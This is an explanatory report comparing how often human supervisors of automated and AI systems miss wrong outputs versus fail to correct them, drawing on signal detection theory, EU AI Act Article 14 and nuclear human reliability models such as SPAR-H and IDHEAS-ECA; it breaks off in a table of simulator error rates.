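# Detecting and correcting wrong automated outputs: which step do human supervisors fail at more often?

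## Noticing a wrong output and putting it right: the two steps and how to compare them

Many automated systems produce readings, recommendations, text or actions that a person must check for errors. Control-room operators, pilots and doctors do this work, as does a shop manager who approves the orders that a stock program drafts each evening. Suppose one draft includes 400 litres of milk for a shop that sells 40 litres a day. If the manager approves the order without noticing that line, the milk arrives in the morning. Even if she notices it, the milk may arrive because she assumes the figure reflects a coming holiday, makes the change after the supplier's cut-off, or changes the wrong line.

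The shop ends up with the same surplus either way, but the supervision failed at different points. It matters whether supervisors more often miss a wrong output or notice it and fail to correct it, because the remedies differ. Better alarms and clearer displays help people who miss faults, but people who see faults and cannot fix them need things like more time, more authority, better training or a stop control that works.

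A "wrong output" here is any reading, recommendation, text or action from an automated system that is incorrect or abnormal and that the supervisor should not let stand.

### Four steps from fault to repair

The manager has four things to do. She must notice that the figure is or may be wrong (detection), work out what is wrong and how to fix it (diagnosis), decide to intervene (decision), and carry out the intervention (execution). Diagnosis matters because a single wrong digit needs a different remedy from a program that has started to double every order. "Correction" covers the last three steps. An override, in which the supervisor rejects, replaces or stops the output, is one form of correction.

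Researchers who study AI supervision use almost the same sequence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which a person monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. In the paper's example, a radiologist spots an inaccurate output from a diagnostic tool, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report.

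How hard a fault is to notice depends on the cues, meaning anything in the supervisor's view that shows the fault, such as an alarm, a contradictory reading or a mistake in a text. The milk order is a silent failure because the program gives no warning, so the manager has to find the fault unaided. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no prompt, and a commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation. Both can stem from automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition that describes the output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

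These terms do not correspond exactly to the two steps. An omission error is usually a failure to notice. A commission error can be a failure at either step, since a person may follow bad advice without suspecting it is wrong, or may doubt it and follow it anyway. Attributing an incident to "automation bias" in a report therefore does not establish which step failed.

### How the two failure rates combine

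Let *m* be the miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor does not notice in time. Let *c* be the correction failure rate, the share of noticed wrong outputs that the supervisor still does not put right in time. Then:

chance that a fault stands = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *c*

The factor (1 − *m*) appears because correction can fail only for faults the supervisor has noticed. The formula assumes that only the supervisor can stop a fault, but in practice a colleague or a separate safety device may stop one that the supervisor let through.

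The total number of uncorrected outputs is not enough to tell which step a supervisor fails at more often. Suppose *m* = 0.30 and *c* = 0.05 for a supervisor who receives 100 wrong outputs. She misses 30 and fails to correct an average of 3.5 of the 70 she notices, which leaves 33.5 uncorrected. With the two values swapped, she misses 5 and fails to correct an average of 28.5 of the other 95, which also leaves 33.5.

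| Out of 100 wrong outputs | *m* = 0.30, *c* = 0.05 | *m* = 0.05, *c* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | 30 | 5 |
| Noticed but not put right | 3.5 | 28.5 |
| Total left standing | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Total if *m* halves | 19.25 | 31.75 |
| Total if *c* halves | 31.75 | 19.25 |

The last two rows are the practical reason for separating the steps. With many misses and few failed corrections, halving the miss rate saves 14.25 faults in every hundred, while halving the correction failure rate saves 1.75. With the values exchanged, so are the gains. In general, halving *m* saves ½*m*(1 − *c*) and halving *c* saves ½*c*(1 − *m*), and a little algebra shows that halving *m* is the better bargain exactly when *m* is larger than *c*. (This says nothing about price. Halving one rate may cost far more than halving the other.)

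The comparison has to be between the two rates, because a count of failures can rank the steps the other way round. Suppose that *m* is 0.30 and *c* is 0.40. Out of 100 faults, the supervisor misses 30 and fails to correct 28 of the 70 detected, so a list of incidents sorted by cause would show more missed faults than failed corrections. Yet the supervisor fails more often per attempt at correction, and halving *c* would lead to 14 more faults being corrected, against 9 for halving *m*. Counts are skewed towards missed faults because every fault has to pass through detection and only some get as far as correction.

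### Three traps in the comparison

**The noticed faults may be the easy ones.** Analysts can normally measure *c* only on faults that somebody noticed, and these are not a random sample, because faults that are easy to notice may also be easy to correct. If so, *c* looks low partly because the harder faults never reached the correction stage, and the formula overstates what better noticing would achieve. In the first column of the table, halving the miss rate brings 15 more faults to the supervisor's attention. If she fails on 5% of these too, she corrects 14.25 of them. If they are subtle and she fails on half of them, she corrects 7.5, which is about half of what the formula predicts but still well above the 1.75 from halving *c*.

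The distortion can also make *c* higher than it would be over all faults. Some faults are easy to notice because they are severe, and a severe fault may have no good remedy. Experimenters, unlike researchers who rely on accident records, can avoid the problem by pointing out every fault to participants and testing only whether they can correct it. This gives a correction failure rate for the whole set of faults.

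**Late noticing can be miscounted as failed correction.** Suppose the supplier's cut-off is eight o'clock, a change takes five minutes to enter, and the manager notices the fault in the milk order at two minutes to eight. The log shows a fault that she noticed and did not correct. An analyst who relies on the log adds it to *c*, although even someone skilled at correcting faults could not have changed the order in time. The definition of the miss rate includes the words "in time" to cover this case. If the supervisor notices a fault too late for a competent person to correct it, it counts as a miss.

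Most records lack the information needed to apply that rule. The analyst needs to know when the fault began, when the first cue appeared, when the supervisor noticed it and when the last chance to act ran out. The time of the cue matters because the system, rather than the supervisor, may have caused the delay. Gaube and colleagues point out that the time between a cue and the failure it warns of limits how timely any intervention can be. If the first cue comes a minute before the damage, even an attentive and competent supervisor may act too late. Fast systems make this problem worse. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats timely intervention as a separate requirement for overseeing AI agents, because they move fast and can act across many systems at once.

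A low miss rate is worth little unless we also know how often the supervisor raised a false alarm by treating a correct output as wrong. If the shop manager struck out every line of every order, she would miss no errors, but she would also reject every correct line and leave the shelves empty.

### Counting false alarms: signal detection theory

Signal detection theory is a standard tool in psychology for describing how people tell a signal from background noise when the evidence is uncertain. When people supervise automation, the signal is a wrong output, and each decision has one of four results.

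| | Supervisor treats it as wrong | Supervisor lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is correct** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

(The textbooks call the fourth cell a "correct rejection", because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present. For a person who reviews outputs that name is confusing.)

The theory separates two things that a miss rate combines. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and response bias is how much evidence the person wants before calling an output wrong. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses the customary labels of "liberal" for a tendency to report a signal and "conservative" for a tendency to report noise.

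*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the simplest version, in which the evidence a person perceives forms two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for noise and one for signal. Sensitivity is the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations. Response bias is the position of the cut-off the person chooses. Moving the cut-off trades misses against false alarms without changing sensitivity.

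For example, two reviewers might each check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The first misses 30 of the wrong outputs and raises false alarms on 45 of the 900 correct ones, or 5%. The second misses only 5 but raises false alarms on 270, or 30%. The second reviewer's miss rate is one-sixth of the first's, but in the equal-width model both have the same sensitivity, about 2.2 standard deviations. The second reviewer flags outputs more readily but is no better at telling wrong ones from correct ones. The reviewer who rejects everything has no sensitivity, since she flags wrong and correct outputs at the same rate.

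The best cut-off depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so the lowest possible miss rate is not always the right target. If letting a wrong order line through does ten times as much harm as querying a correct one, the manager should query any line with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being wrong and let the rest through. Some of the lines let through will be wrong, even though the policy is sensible.

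False alarms can also do direct harm, because a supervisor can replace a correct output with a wrong one. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital tool, DocBot, that is right in 90% of cases and is supervised by doctors who are right in 80%. A doctor who overrode DocBot whenever they disagreed would increase the number of wrong results from 100 to 200 in every thousand, even though she might well catch many of DocBot's mistakes.

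*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures in studies of AI assistance, accuracy and the rate at which people agree with the AI, can look the same for two designs even when the design changes how much evidence people require. If a study reports only the share of AI mistakes that people caught, readers cannot tell whether people got better at spotting mistakes or just objected more often.

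### Detection and intervention in accounts of human oversight

Recent work on human oversight of AI also separates noticing errors from correcting them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on reliable error detection, and they propose using signal detection theory to study it. They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, so someone must choose a standard of fairness before misses or false alarms can be counted. They describe detection as one half of oversight and effective intervention as the other. Gaube and colleagues, who include Langer and Baum, call monitoring and intervention the two fundamental processes of oversight.

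Sterz and colleagues draw a similar distinction from the philosophy of moral responsibility. They argue that an effective supervisor needs "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would reduce the risk) and "causal power" (the ability to make a real difference). A supervisor whose stop button is broken still has the knowledge but lacks the power. They add two further conditions, self-control and fitting intentions. A supervisor who sees the fault and has a working stop button will still not correct it if they do not care.

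These accounts all separate noticing a wrong output from correcting it, but they do not all draw the line in the same place. Epistemic access includes knowing what to do as well as knowing that something is wrong, and Gaube and colleagues count interpreting cues as part of monitoring. Both definitions put part of diagnosis under noticing. Some nuclear reliability models that assign error probabilities to operators' tasks also treat detection and diagnosis as one step.

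Whether diagnosis counts as part of detection or correction can reverse the answer. Suppose that out of 100 faults, a supervisor fails to notice 10, notices but misdiagnoses 20, and correctly diagnoses but fails to stop 5. If diagnosis is part of correction, the miss rate is 10% and the correction failure rate is 25 out of 90, or 28%. If diagnosis is part of detection, the miss rate is 30% and the correction failure rate is 5 out of 70, or 7%. The supervisor fails to stop the same 35 faults either way. A finding that "detection" is the weak step is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which step included diagnosis.

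The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch* (2025) calls oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. That is a reasonable test of whether supervision is worth having, but it measures only the combined result of the two steps. In the worked example, the total was 33.5 whichever step was weak, so a test based on results can't show which step is the weak one.

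### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law makes a similar distinction. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must deliver such a system in a form that gives its human overseers several separate abilities. They must be able to monitor the system with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", interpret its output correctly, decide to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and intervene in its operation or halt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

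In that order, the items on the list nearly match the four steps of noticing, diagnosing, deciding and executing. The match is imperfect because the phrase "detecting and addressing" combines noticing an error with correcting it. Still, the list includes the power to override and the power to stop as separate points, and a system with an excellent stop button but no means of spotting anomalies would not comply.

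The article requires that people be able to do these things, but it sets no limit on how often they may miss an error or fail to correct one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a clear standard for "effective" oversight as still to be worked out. The two steps also differ in how far a law can secure them. An inspector can press a stop button and see whether the system halts, but it is much harder to establish whether the person next to it would know when to press it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly argues that a rule can guarantee that intervention is possible, but not that the person can still tell when it is warranted.

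Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) caution that measures against over-reliance may lead people to discount AI outputs too heavily, and that providers may have an incentive to design systems that encourage such overcorrection. In signal detection terms, a warning about automation bias may shift the response bias without improving sensitivity, so that misses fall and false alarms rise. Laux and Ruschemeier add that overcorrection may suit the article's purpose, since too many objections may be preferable to too few when the law's aim is to reduce risk.

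The duty does not apply yet. The original deadlines for high-risk systems were August 2026 and August 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them in July 2026, citing the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas of use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. These dates do not depend on when the standards appear, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already in use before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

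## Error probabilities in nuclear human reliability models

The AI Act does not give human failure rates, but nuclear safety analysts have been estimating them since the 1970s because they need these rates to calculate the risk of a reactor accident. For example, if a plant's safety depends on operators opening a valve within half an hour, analysts have to estimate the probability that the operators will fail to do so.

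Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person fails at a defined task under defined conditions, called the human error probability (HEP). Engineers use HEPs in probabilistic risk assessments, which calculate how often an initial fault could grow into an accident. They draw the possible sequences of events as a tree. At each branching point, a pump, a safety system or an operator either does what the sequence requires or fails to do it. Engineers multiply the frequency of the initial fault by the failure probabilities along one path to get the frequency of the accident at the end of it. They can work out the probabilities for equipment from technical knowledge and service records, but for operators they need HEPs.

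If a cooling fault occurs once in 100 years, the backup pump fails to start automatically one time in 100, and the operators then fail to start it by hand one time in 100, an accident happens once in a million years. If the operators instead fail one time in ten, it happens once in 100,000 years, so their failure rate affects the accident rate as much as the pump's does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses risk assessments based on such calculations to review licence changes and judge the seriousness of incidents, and NRC staff describe human reliability as a significant contributor to a plant's overall risk.

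Some of these methods assign separate probabilities to different parts of the operator's task, so they may be useful for comparing how often operators fail to notice a fault with how often they fail to correct it.

### THERP: diagnosis against the clock

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published the full form of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in a 1983 handbook. The analyst looks through a long set of tables for the closest match to each of the operator's tasks. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes how to do this as part of a probabilistic risk assessment.

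One of the handbook's tables gives the probability that control-room staff have failed to diagnose an abnormal event within a given time. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) cites the values below from that table. The last column compares them with 0.001, the handbook's figure for several simple errors of action, such as operating the wrong control in a clearly laid-out group.

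| Time since the event began | Chance of failed diagnosis | Compared with an action error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.0 | 1,000 times as likely |
| 20 minutes | 0.1 | 100 times as likely |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 | 10 times as likely |
| 1 hour | 0.001 | Equally likely |
| 1 day | 0.0001 | One-tenth as likely |

In THERP, whether diagnosis or action is the weaker step depends on how much time the crew has. A crew with 20 minutes is far more likely to fail at diagnosis than to press the wrong button, but pressing the wrong button becomes the more likely error when the crew has a whole day.

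The table is also of little use for judging silent failures. It covers "annunciated" events, meaning those signalled by control-room alarms, and measures time from when the operators receive that cue. Most of the possible errors after that are in working out what the alarms mean. A fault that sets off no alarm might go unnoticed for the whole hour, and the values don't allow for that.

### SPAR-H: 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action

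THERP takes considerable training to apply. Researchers at what is now Idaho National Laboratory developed a much simpler method for the NRC, which they released in 1995 and last revised in 2005. Its name is Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis, or SPAR-H. Instead of searching for a matching task, the analyst decides whether the job involves diagnosis, action or both, and starts from a nominal HEP, meaning the expected error rate under ordinary conditions. The nominal HEP is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. For a job that involves both, the analyst adds them:

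0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011

That is about one failure in 90 attempts, and diagnosis accounts for ten-elevenths of it. (The formula for combining two steps gives 0.01099.)

These numbers do not show that operators fail to notice faults ten times as often as they fail to correct them, partly because "diagnosis" in SPAR-H covers much more than noticing. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) defines it as the entire range of cognitive processing, from interpreting complicated information to "just deciding to act". If an operator hears the alarm at once, correctly suspects a leak and then chooses the wrong remedy, SPAR-H would count this as a failure of diagnosis, even though the operator noticed the fault and failed to correct it. The action value covers only execution.

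The 0.01 also depends on how much time operators are assumed to have. Boring and Blackman trace it to the 30-minute row of the THERP table, which the developers chose because of a rule of thumb in reactor design that operators should have 30 minutes before they must act. If they had used the 20-minute row, diagnosis would look 100 times as error-prone as action, and if they had used the one-hour row, the two would look equally error-prone.

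The action value is, surprisingly, based partly on error probabilities for reading tasks. Some of its support does come from an action task in the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which put the chance of wrongly activating a switch, assuming no error in the decision, at 0.001. But Boring and Blackman also list several THERP tasks with the same HEP, and some of these involve reading. The errors include choosing the wrong display from a set that look alike, when no alarm points to the right one, and misreading a digital indicator or a meter during a quick check. Either error could lead someone to miss a wrong reading. Whaley and colleagues describe the action value as the error rate for things like pressing a button or turning a dial, and their description leaves out the reading tasks.

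The tenfold gap is between errors in a broad category of thinking, with half an hour allowed after an alarm, and a mixture of simple slips that includes some failures to notice. It therefore does not measure the difference between detection and correction.

### How performance shaping factors change the gap

Few incidents happen under ordinary conditions, so the analyst adjusts the nominal HEPs for performance shaping factors, which are conditions, such as time pressure or poor displays, that raise or lower an HEP. SPAR-H has eight: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics (the design of displays and controls), fitness for duty, and work processes. Each has several levels, and each level has a multiplier. High stress doubles an HEP and a highly complex task multiplies it by five, so together they raise the chance of failure from 0.01 to 0.1 for diagnosis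 and from 0.001 to 0.01 for action.

The table shows some of the multipliers in the 2005 version and the HEPs that they produce one at a time.

| Condition | Multiplier for diagnosis | Multiplier for action | Diagnosis HEP | Action HEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Barely adequate time | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| No procedure available | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
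| Missing or misleading displays or controls | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Little experience or training | 10 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Poor work processes | 2 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Obvious diagnosis | 0.1 | none | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Most conditions have the same multiplier in both columns, so the tenfold gap remains even when conditions are poor. The multipliers match because THERP usually offered a value for only one of the two kinds of activity, and in the 1995 version the developers applied the resulting multiplier to both. For example, the multiplier of 50 for a missing or misleading interface comes from THERP's estimate for people using a control that works against strong expectations, such as a knob that turns the "wrong" way. The 0.5 for diagnosis with a misleading display is therefore based on an estimate about operating controls rather than diagnosis.

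The last row matters most for the comparison. The conference version of *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2012) allows analysts to call a diagnosis "obvious" when a single simple event has occurred, the indications are clear, and the operators have met the situation before, at least in training. Its example is an uncomplicated turbine trip (an automatic shutdown of the turbine) that sets off several consistent alarms. Diagnosis and action then have equal HEPs. If the crew also has extra time to think, a further multiplier of 0.1 lowers the diagnosis HEP to 0.0001, making errors ten times as likely in action as in diagnosis.

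A shortage of time also counts entirely against diagnosis. Under the 2011 guidance, the analyst should first set aside enough time for the action, plus a small margin, and leave the rest for diagnosis. Suppose a crew has 25 minutes and needs 15 for the action, which leaves 10 for diagnosis. If the crew needs all 10, time for diagnosis is "barely adequate" and its HEP rises to 0.1, while the HEP for action stays at 0.001. A faster way of carrying out the action would have relieved the shortage just as well.

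### IDHEAS-ECA: a separate value for detection

A more recent NRC method has a separate error probability for noticing. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in its final form in 2022, replaced an edition that Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020) had written under the same title. Both editions divide an operator's task into five functions: detection, understanding (making sense of the situation), decision-making (which includes choosing a strategy and planning), execution, and coordination between teams. Coordination covers communication and joint work by separate groups, such as a control room and an emergency centre.

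The failure probability for each function after detection is conditional on the earlier functions succeeding. For execution, it is the chance that operators fail to carry out the response after noticing the cue, understanding it and choosing the right plan. This matches the definition of the correction failure rate. Apart from one complication involving misleading information, detection corresponds to the miss rate, and the other functions together correspond to the correction failure rate.

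To calculate the HEP for one function, the analyst starts with three base factors: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Each contributes a probability, and they combine as follows:

base HEP = 1 − (1 − *P*<sub>information</sub>) × (1 − *P*<sub>familiarity</sub>) × (1 − *P*<sub>complexity</sub>)

If none of the three causes any difficulty, the base HEP does not fall to zero. The method sets a floor of 0.0001 for detection and execution and 0.001 for the other functions. The analyst then adjusts the base for up to 17 further performance shaping factors, which the NRC calls performance-influencing factors:

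HEP = base HEP × [1 + (*w*<sub>1</sub> − 1) + (*w*<sub>2</sub> − 1) + …] ÷ *R*

Each weight *w* is the ratio of the error rate with the condition to the error rate without it. *R* is a recovery factor for the chance that operators catch their own error, and it is 1 unless the analyst can justify a higher value. For detection, heavy smoke has a weight of 5 and extreme cold a weight of 2. Together they multiply the base error probability by 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, whereas SPAR-H would multiply the weights and get 10.

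The functions needed for a task then combine in the same way as the base factors:

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − *P*<sub>detection</sub>) × (1 − *P*<sub>understanding</sub>) × (1 − *P*<sub>decision</sub>) × …

With only two steps, this is equivalent to the formula *m* + (1 − *m*) × *c*. A separate term covers the chance that the job takes longer than the time available even if nobody makes a mistake.

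The base values for familiarity in the 2022 edition are below, with the floors in the top row.

| Scenario | Detection | Understanding | Decision-making | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and well trained | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Trained for but infrequent | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Unfamiliar and rarely performed | 0.012 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| Extremely rare, such as the Fukushima accident | 0.033 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

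In the first two rows, noticing and execution fail equally often, and the thinking steps between them fail ten times as often. SPAR-H also has a tenfold gap, but here the gap separates thinking from both noticing and execution.

The second row shows the effect of grouping with real figures. Grouping detection with understanding and decision-making as "diagnosis", as SPAR-H does, gives a combined failure rate of about 0.021, against 0.001 for execution, so diagnosis appears to fail about 21 times as often. If the analyst instead keeps detection separate and groups everything after it as correction, the failure rates are 0.001 for detection and about 0.021 for correction.

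### What happens when no alarm sounds

Those values assume that the cue is easy to find. The complexity tables cover cases where it isn't. Detection has a base value of 0.05 (500 times the floor) when no alarm or instruction prompts it and personnel must actively search for the information. The value rises to 0.1 (1,000 times the floor) when there is no cue or mental model, so that detection depends entirely on the operator's experience and knowledge.

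However, more signals do not always help. The probability that an operator fails to detect a fault is 0.003 with fewer than seven competing signals but 0.3 with more than 20. By these figures, an operator is six times as likely to miss a fault among more than 20 competing signals as to miss one that has no alarm.

The error probability for execution is 0.001 for a straightforward procedure with many steps and 0.01 when the criteria for carrying out the action are complicated or ambiguous. It is 0.05 when people at different locations must coordinate closely, and 0.1 when operators have to break away from a response that training has made automatic.

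Misleading information is harder to classify as a problem of noticing or of correcting. The NRC applies the information factor only to understanding and decision-making, with a value of 0.3 for each when a key piece of information is misleading. If an operator reads a normal figure on a stuck temperature gauge and carries on, an analyst would probably record a failure of understanding, because the operator read the gauge correctly. But the operator has also failed to notice that the gauge's output is wrong, so some of the failures that IDHEAS-ECA places under understanding are misses.

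### A drifting controller

An example shows how the relative likelihood of detection and correction errors changes. Suppose an automatic controller that should keep the water in a tank at a fixed level starts to drift, and the level slowly rises. The level gauge still reads correctly. The operators must notice the rise and follow a long but straightforward procedure to take manual control.

With no alarm, the error probability is 0.05 for detection and 0.001 for execution. The chance that the fault goes uncorrected is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051. Nearly all of this comes from operators not noticing the drift, so eliminating execution errors would prevent only about one failure in 50.

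If the same fault sets off a clear alarm but the criteria for carrying out the response are ambiguous, the probability of a detection error falls to its minimum of 0.0001 and the probability of an execution error rises to 0.01. The chance that the fault goes uncorrected is then about 0.0101, and this time almost all of it comes from execution errors.

Two things changed between those cases, so it helps to separate them.

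| Alarm and procedure | Detection | Execution | Chance that the fault stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm, straightforward procedure | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.051 |
| No alarm, ambiguous criteria | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0595 |
| Clear alarm, straightforward procedure | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| Clear alarm, ambiguous criteria | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |

Without the alarm, detection is more likely to fail than execution, whichever procedure the crew has. The alarm reverses this order under both procedures, and the ambiguous criteria then only widen the gap.

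The example so far leaves out understanding and decision-making, which are the least reliable functions in most of the familiarity table. The next table adds them, assuming the straightforward procedure, enough time, a single team and no complications apart from the scenario's familiarity. "Correction" combines understanding, decision-making and execution.

| Scenario | Detection without an alarm | Detection with an alarm | Correction |
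|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and well trained | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Trained for but infrequent | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.022 |
| Unfamiliar and rarely performed | 0.061 | 0.012 | 0.22 |
| Extremely rare | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.68 |

When an alarm sounds, operators are more likely to fail at correction than at detection in every row. When no alarm sounds, they are more likely to fail at detection only in the two scenarios the crew has trained for. In an unfamiliar scenario, operators who notice the drift are more likely to fail to correct it than they were to miss it.

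The NRC warns analysts not to count the same difficulty twice, and the detection values without an alarm may include some double counting. The value for unfamiliar scenarios already accounts for having to notice signs outside the task, which overlaps with the value for a missing alarm. Removing the overlap would lower the error probabilities for detection in the last two rows and make correction look even weaker by comparison. In the first two rows, the detection value would stay at about 0.05, so the order of the two steps would not change in any row.

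### How far the numbers can be trusted

A fair criticism is that much of this arithmetic rests on old data and judgement. The nominal values in SPAR-H have not changed since 1995, and they go back to documents from 1975 and 1983. According to Boring and Blackman, the developers inferred its multipliers for helpful conditions, such as good displays, by expert judgement, so these have no direct link to THERP or to empirical data. Boring and Blackman also caution that performance shaping factors may not multiply one another or act independently. NRC staff say that many older methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainties are occasionally large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions.

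IDHEAS-ECA was partly a response to that weakness, and it draws on a much wider collection of error data. NRC staff gave the most weight to operating data from nuclear plants and the least to laboratory experiments with students. The data available up to July 2019 left some values missing, so the staff used interpolation, reasoning and engineering judgement to fill the gaps. Where research showed that a condition harms performance but gave no usable error rate, they entered a placeholder weight of 1.1 or 1.2. The published values are single numbers without uncertainty ranges, so readers cannot tell from the number alone whether a value of 0.05 is well supported or a guess.

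Erik Hollnagel, who developed another human reliability method called CREAM, objects more basically that "human error probability" (HEP) is a misunderstood and misleading term. Human reliability analysis developed to supply risk calculations with a probability of failure at every branching point, so analysts came to treat the operator as one more component that either works or fails. But an operator's HEP describes the person, the display, the procedure and the event together, whereas a valve's failure rate can describe the valve alone. In IDHEAS-ECA, the same operator's chance of missing a fault rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 when every cue disappears. A branch with two outcomes also fits poorly with people who notice a fault late or repair half of it.

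Analysts can reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that the calculation needs some figure for the operators. In the cooling example, leaving them out means assuming either that they always start the pump, which makes the accident impossible, or that they never do, which makes it happen once in 10,000 years. A rough estimate between those extremes is more useful than either. Analysts also use performance shaping factors because conditions matter so much, and the NRC requires them to describe the scenario in detail before they calculate anything.

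The developers do not claim much precision either. Boring and Blackman write that SPAR-H "does not guarantee valid HEP estimates", and they advise analysts to check the results against plant history, other analyses and expert views. The NRC has published a comparison of several methods' predictions with crews' performance in a simulator. NRC staff plan to update the IDHEAS-ECA values as more training data come in, but the method still needs testing. Six analysts used its software to calculate HEPs at a 2019 workshop, and the NRC says the exercise neither verified nor validated the method.

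This defence works better for a risk assessment, where the right order of magnitude may be enough, than for a comparison of two steps whose failure probabilities sometimes differ by less than a factor of ten. In the trained but infrequent scenario without an alarm, the probability of failure is 0.051 for detection and 0.022 for correction. If the value for a missing alarm were ten times too high, the probability for detection would drop to 0.006 and correction would become the weaker step. The results for faults with a clear alarm are more robust, because they would reverse only if the detection values were at least 18 times too low relative to those for correction.

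## What simulator crews and plant records show

The error probabilities in these models depend partly on judgement, so it helps to compare them with counts of what operators actually did. Plant records supply some of these counts but omit much of the information needed to calculate an error rate. Plants write event reports when something goes wrong, not each time an operator reads a gauge correctly, so an analyst who finds ten misread gauges in the reports still has to estimate how many gauges the staff read. Event reports can also make correction look worse than it is, because errors that operators put right within seconds may never be reported. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra did not rely on plant records alone when they compiled the error data behind IDHEAS-ECA in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*.

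A full-scope simulator is a working replica of a plant's control room, in which licensed crews practise for accidents. Recordings of whole sessions supply the missing counts, because analysts can count correct actions as well as errors. The conference paper *Simulator data on human error probabilities* describes an early attempt from 1981, in which researchers searched tapes of every control that operators had moved. These tapes can show that nobody opened a valve, but not whether the crew missed the alarm, misread the situation or forgot the valve.

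### How the Korean programme counts errors

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute designed its programme, Human Reliability Data Extraction (HuREX), to cover the steps before the action as well. Kim, Park and colleagues (2016) describe how it works in *Estimating HEPs and PSF Effects Using Full-Scope Simulator Data*. Analysts watch video of a training session, read the logs of controls and plant measurements, and follow the crew's written procedures one instruction at a time. They store the results in the OPERA database.

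The analysts split each instruction into its smallest tasks. "Start pump D" contains two, because the shift supervisor must tell an operator to start the pump and the operator must start it. "Verify that valve A has opened" also contains two, because the supervisor must ask for the check and the operator must read and report the valve's state.

Each task the crew should perform counts as one opportunity. An error, or "unsafe act", is a skipped or wrongly performed task that departs from procedure or normal practice and could harm the plant's safety, directly or indirectly. The error rate for skipped tasks is the number skipped divided by all opportunities. For tasks done wrongly, the total excludes skipped tasks, because an operator who never starts a task cannot do it wrongly. In one set of sessions, supervisors had 845 occasions to direct a control action. They skipped 52 (6.2%) and gave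 a wrong direction on 16 of the remaining 793 (2.0%). The 2.0% rate is conditional in the same way as the correction failure rate.

### Error rates in Korean control rooms

The largest published set of counts comes from 165 training sessions held between 2017 and 2019 in simulators of a digital control room, where operators work at computer screens. The faults ranged from a failed valve to a loss of all mains and backup power. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) lists the errors by task type, and adding them up gives these totals.

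| Activity | Errors | Opportunities | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 27 | 22,792 | 0.12% |
| Interpreting the situation | 1 | 213 | 0.5% |
| Planning and directing the response (older rooms) | 84 | 5,186 | 1.6% |
| Execution | 77 | 3,771 | 2.0% |

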